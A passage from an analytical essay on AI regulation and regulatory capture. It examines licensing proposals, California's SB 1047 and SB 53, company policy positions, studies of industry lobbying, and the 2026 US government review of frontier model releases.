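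Altman said a compute threshold could go up or down, and would go down as developers found more efficient algorithms. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year and the agency lowered the threshold to match, a threshold of 100 units of compute would fall to 25 in two years. A start-up that trains its models with 30 units would be exempt at first but later need a licence, even though it had not grown. To keep small companies exempt, the agency would have to leave the threshold unchanged or raise it, which would also exempt models as capable as those it once considered dangerous.

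### A worked example

A hypothetical licence that costs $20 million a year in fees, tests and paperwork would take 0.1% of revenue at a firm that brings in $20 billion a year and 50% at one that brings in $40 million. Such a licence looks like a strong barrier to entry.

But the large firm also has to wait for approval. Suppose it has just finished a model worth $10 billion, which loses half its remaining value every six months. After a three-month wait, the model is worth about 71% of what it was (the square root of one half). That is a loss of $2.9 billion, nearly 150 times the fee. To make up for the fee and the delay, weaker competition would have to raise the firm's income from the devalued model by about 42%. The firm's older model would earn a little extra in the meantime, but this is still a lot to expect from keeping out a few start-ups.

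A licence costs a firm much less if the firm would have waited to release its model anyway. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, then its best model, before releasing it. If a government review had run alongside those tests, the licence would have cost OpenAI little beyond the fee. It would have delayed rivals who tested less, which is unfair to them but is also the purpose of a safety rule.

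If small developers are exempt, the start-up pays nothing and faces no delay, while the large firm pays $20 million and may lose $2.9 billion. If the start-up is a real competitor, it also gains a three-month head start. A purely selfish incumbent should oppose this version of the rule, which is close to the one OpenAI's post describes. Altman also said at the hearing that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. These statements are the best evidence in the 2023 record against a simple charge of capture.

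The exemption is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm keeps it only while its models stay below the threshold. Suppose the start-up could build a better model that would bring in another $15 million a year but require a $20 million licence. It would do better to stay as it is or sell itself to a company that already has a licence. Very few of the incumbents' many small competitors would then grow. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would reduce the start-up's payment to $40,000, but the tests would cost as much as before, and the government or the larger firms would have to pay for them. A lower fee also wouldn't shorten the wait for a licence, which a start-up living on investors' money may not survive.

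An exemption or a cheap licence would do little to help the developer of an open-weight model above the threshold. Microsoft's blueprint says that the most capable models should run in licensed data centres and be monitored after release. An open-weight developer cannot ensure either, so it could not comply, whatever the licence cost. In 2023 this would have threatened Meta, a large company that was giving away the parameters of its Llama models. Smith's September testimony lists the effect on open-source models among the matters "to deeply consider" but does not discuss it further.

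### Self-interest, sincerity or both

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He thought requiring licences for AI would crush innovation. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has also accused large AI companies of seeking regulatory capture.

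Both men have money at stake. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. Casado's firm invests in them, and in December 2023 it led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. The firm also owned shares in OpenAI, so its interests were mixed. These interests do not make the two critics wrong, but a reader who discounts Altman's testimony because of his position should discount theirs as well.

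Some evidence suggests that Altman meant what he said. Blumenthal read out a sentence Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman had no AI company to protect at the time. He also told Kennedy that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which removes the simplest selfish motive, though a chief executive can want a company to win without owning any of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI who testified beside him, vouched for his sincerity, but this is weak evidence because Marcus was judging by how Altman looked from the next chair.

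Witnesses at the hearing recognized the risk of regulatory capture. Marcus warned of rules so heavy "that only the big players can do it". When asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman described a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't".

Still, the companies' positions largely matched their businesses. OpenAI, which had the leading model, wanted licences for leading models. Microsoft, which owned some of the world's largest data centres, wanted licences for data centres as well. IBM, which mostly sold AI tools to other businesses, told the senators that it saw no need for a new agency and that government should regulate particular uses of AI. In September the chief scientist of Nvidia, which sells chips across the industry, called uncontrollable general intelligence "science fiction". People can sincerely believe what suits their employer, and companies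 tend to hire and promote those who do. Altman's emphasis had shifted by May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he asked the Senate that month for regulation that "does not slow us down".

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle offered a way to resolve this argument, which he called "Baptists and bootleggers." Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they had no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, while the bootleggers worked quietly for the same result, and the two groups did not have to conspire.

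In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe and have no commercial stake, and the bootleggers would be companies that want to protect their models from competition. Altman may have been both, which Yandle's story doesn't quite allow for. The story also applies to opponents of licensing. Researchers who believe in open science argue against licences on principle, and investors in open-weight companies stand to profit if those researchers succeed.

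### Judging the rule instead of the motive

Yandle's account suggests looking closely at the form of a rule, because profiteers get what they want through its form. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmentalists got a strict law, and eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur, kept their customers. A plain limit on emissions would have let each power station choose the cheaper way to clean up, so one can see what was wrong with the scrubber rule without knowing anyone's motives for supporting it.

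An AI licence's effect on competition depends on who needs one, what it costs, how long it takes, and whether a competent newcomer can get it. The motives of the people who propose a licence don't determine whether it will ruin small companies or prevent a disaster. The useful comparison is between each requirement and the least restrictive rule that would do the same job.

Some of the 2023 proposals pass this test more easily than others. A requirement to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons is hard to replace with anything milder, and the government could run the tests itself so that small firms didn't have to pay. A requirement to use licensed data centres is harder to defend. It would rule out open-weight models above the threshold, which makes sense only if those models are too dangerous for anyone to download. If the threshold were set too low, the requirement would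 mainly protect companies that sell access to their own models.

Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", so Congress should let people harmed by AI sue the companies instead of requiring licenses. A right to sue imposes no fee or waiting period on new companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more.

Complaints also came from the opposite direction. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the September hearing that companies use audits and assessments to turn the law into box-ticking. If he is right, a licence could do little for safety and be easy for a large company to get, but still be too expensive for a small one.

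Motive matters when a regulator has to take a company's word for something. An agency that asks OpenAI or Microsoft where to set the licensing threshold can't easily check the answer without experts who earn nothing from either closed or open models, and there were few such experts in 2023.

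## What companies and the US government did after 2023

Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman had asked for. California's legislature was the first to try to impose binding rules on the developers of the most capable models, and OpenAI opposed the attempt.

### Two California bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued if a model caused a catastrophe.

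OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 to oppose the bill. Kwon said it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2023, Altman had asked Congress for much stricter rules.

In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove from the bill a proposed new state agency and most of the powers to enforce it before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted much of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Google, Meta and many start-up investors opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because its size threshold would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

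A company worried about cheap imitators had little to gain from SB 1047, because the imitators would have been below the bill's threshold. OpenAI's opposition therefore fits a selfish motive as well as a sincere one. But it doesn't fit Cochrane's remark that Big Tech was "using AI safety fear" to squash its rivals, since most of Big Tech argued against the bill in 2024. The bill might even have hurt open-weight developers such as Meta, because they would have stayed answerable for a downloaded model that someone else had cheaply modified. OpenAI sold access to closed models and could have hoped to profit from Meta's difficulty.

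In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Four months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost. An American licence would have slowed OpenAI without stopping DeepSeek, so it may not have appealed to OpenAI even though the company now faced the kind of imitator that Cochrane has in mind.

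Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about the model on release and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

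These thresholds put very little burden on entrants. A start-up with no revenue could train a very large model and would only have to file some paperwork with the state. A company just over the revenue line would risk losing 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation, which gives it little reason to stay small, and it would not have to wait for approval.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that the leading developers already did much of what the bill required. OpenAI did not endorse it. OpenAI had asked Newsom in an August 2025 letter for California to treat companies as compliant if they followed European or federal safety arrangements.

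On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, and SB 53 was part of his case. Amodei replied that the law exempted start-ups and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption.

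On SB 53 alone, Amodei has the stronger argument. Sacks would have a stronger case if many states passed laws with different thresholds, since a start-up exempt in California might then need lawyers in a dozen other states. So far the states have mostly been restrained. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

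### What the two companies want now

By June 2026 both companies were asking Congress for compulsory testing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law based on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Cochrane proposed a similar rule in 2015 for agencies that take too long. Semafor reported that Altman was promoting the plan on Capitol Hill that week.

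OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Its plan keeps the state requirements and adds compulsory evaluation, so as written it would be stricter than the laws it replaces. The risk is that Congress passes the override but weakens the rest. Replacing stronger state laws with a weak federal one would be a typical way for an industry to benefit from regulation. Tech Policy Press (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state laws on developing AI models for three years.

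One clause in OpenAI's blueprint looks like a barrier to entry. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, though no particular result would be required. OpenAI would have its models evaluated anyway, but nobody may be responsible for submitting a free, downloadable model. A contractor could submit its own installation of such a model, since the blueprint calls for evaluating systems as deployed, but it would then bear a cost that OpenAI's customers avoid.

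Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be given legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Small start-ups would be exempt, but a newcomer with no sales would be covered if its investors funded that much spending. Cochrane's hypothetical rival, which spends $1 billion to imitate a $100 billion model, would be almost exactly at the spending threshold.

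Anthropic's proposal is much closer than the other to what Cochrane fears, because an official who can block a product can ask for something in return for approving it. Anthropic (2026) says in the proposal that it is more confident about some parts than others.

### Two studies of industry influence

The companies' positions on a few bills are a small sample, but two groups of researchers have studied AI lobbying more widely. Both describe companies as mostly trying to weaken or prevent rules.

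Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at American and European think tanks and advocacy groups. They interviewed nobody at a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed participants a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting (steering what the debate is about) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy to officials in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

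Most of the experts feared that this influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said AI developers weren't trying to protect their products through regulation because those products were not yet a commercial success, a reason that is much weaker now. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry didn't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". If training costs a billion dollars, few newcomers can afford it, so a licence keeps out hardly anyone else. This is a good reply to the fear that licences would protect frontier companies from new rivals at the frontier, but it does not cover an imitator who gets close for much less money.

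A former congressional staffer suggested another motive, which fits SB 53 rather well. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Those competitors are other large companies that have been less careful, and making them catch up may be good for everyone.

The interviews show which channels informed outsiders see companies using, but not how often the companies get what they want. People who work in advocacy may also notice lobbying against rules more readily than lobbying for them. No American law on general-purpose AI was in force in early 2024, so there was little to capture. Most of the experts did not think that US policy had been captured.

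Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less keen in private. If so, a public call for licensing may be an easy way to look responsible when licensing is unlikely to follow, rather than a sincere request or an attempt at regulatory capture.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of corporate capture, from lobbying and private meetings to hiring former officials, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common justification for them was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in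 15.

The results depended heavily on how the team chose articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people labeled each article, and at first they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and had no mechanism in common on 35. They settled the differences after much discussion, but someone else using the same list might well arrive at other totals. The team states that the study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

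The study's definition of capture is much broader than Cochrane's. Ignoring or misreading existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, accounts for nearly a third of the instances, but a company that breaks copyright law isn't steering a regulator. The study's list includes playing down the risks of AI but not exaggerating them to obtain a rule. A company that lobbied for licences would be counted under lobbying, together with companies that lobbied against them. The study could therefore have missed the behaviour Cochrane describes even if it were fairly common.

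Still, it would be odd if the people interviewed in 2024 and the Reuters reporters had all missed a large campaign for barriers to entry. Cochrane's account seems wrong about the purpose of most AI lobbying up to early 2025, though it could still be right about particular rules.

### The release controls of 2026

The US government began to control the release of AI models in June 2026, without going through Congress. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and given it only to chosen partners. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the order itself states that nothing in the relevant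 section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available version, Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The department had used export controls, which the government normally applies to goods such as advanced chips. Lawfare called it the first time anyone had enforced them to control access to an AI model.

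White House officials at first said the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get round their safeguards. Tech Policy Press reported that security experts thought this might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the department allowed Mythos 5 back for about 100 approved users. Tech Policy Press quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as telling Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models were back on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

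On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" for users, since OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the go-ahead for a general launch. The following week, CNBC reported, in a story ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use new models early. A White House official denied that the government gives approvals.

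The administration finished its framework for voluntary review in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot say for certain which models it covers or who has seen it. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", November 2026).

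### Who was steering whom

Cochrane's 2015 questions about discretion and fair procedure apply closely to these events. He asks whether a company can read the rule and know that it complies. Most companies could not read the framework, and those that did would have learned little. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. Cochrane also asks whether a company may go ahead or must seek permission. The order lets companies go ahead without permission, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it is safer to ask first. He also wants the accused to see the evidence and have somewhere to appeal. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

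It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, for the same reason that the Federal Reserve hides its stress-test scenarios, and because the questions might help criminals. But the Cato Institute (2026) sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. Companies ought to know whether their models will be tested, even if they can't see the questions in advance.

The framework does better on speed, with a wait of 30 days compared with the Civil Aeronautics Board's six years. On Cochrane's six-month half-life, a 30-day delay still costs a developer about 11% of what a model would have earned, unless the developer would have spent that time testing anyway. By the same arithmetic, the 19 days that Anthropic's two models were off the market cost the company about 7% of their remaining income.

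Most of this looks like a government using discretion over companies rather than the largest developers steering the regulator, since the government forced one company to withdraw its best products and delayed another's. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the change has shaken the industry and that some people in it long for Biden-style rules. Anthropic had asked for a legal power to block releases, along with independent tests and a legal process. Two days later, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's own releases without those safeguards.

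The two-way bargain Cochrane described in 2015 fits these events better than Stigler's version of capture, but only partly. Anthropic had been in a legal fight since February with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. Just Security notes that nobody had explained why the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a connection to that dispute. OpenAI did as the government asked and had its general release within two weeks. A chief executive who compared the two cases might well conclude that companies do better when they comply.

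The action also has an innocent explanation, which is that Mythos was good at breaking into computers. Even the Center for American Progress, which is very critical of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate, so retaliation is suspected but unproven. In Cochrane's account, obedient companies also receive protection from competitors, but there is no clear sign that OpenAI received any.

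### Entrants and open-weight models

The framework as Axios describes it leaves out the firms that Cochrane worries about. It excludes open models and, by its own terms, does not restrict them once released. It also seems likely to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The review therefore delays the leaders but not the imitators, which is the opposite of what an incumbent would design. The exclusion of open models may not last, since The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering extending the framework to them.

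Large companies would be on both sides of that fight. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem, and a chipmaker has good commercial reasons to want one.

Secrecy could still harm small companies that the framework exempts. In September, 28 organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Semafor reported that the administration had generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

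The letter gives no example of a company that has suffered, and the harm so far is a prediction. The prediction is plausible because a newcomer that succeeds would reach the "state of the art" threshold. During a review, according to Axios, a developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log everyone who does. OpenAI can plan for that because officials have briefed the leading companies. A start-up whose next model might qualify would have to find the money for these precautions without knowing whether they were required, and its investors could not check.
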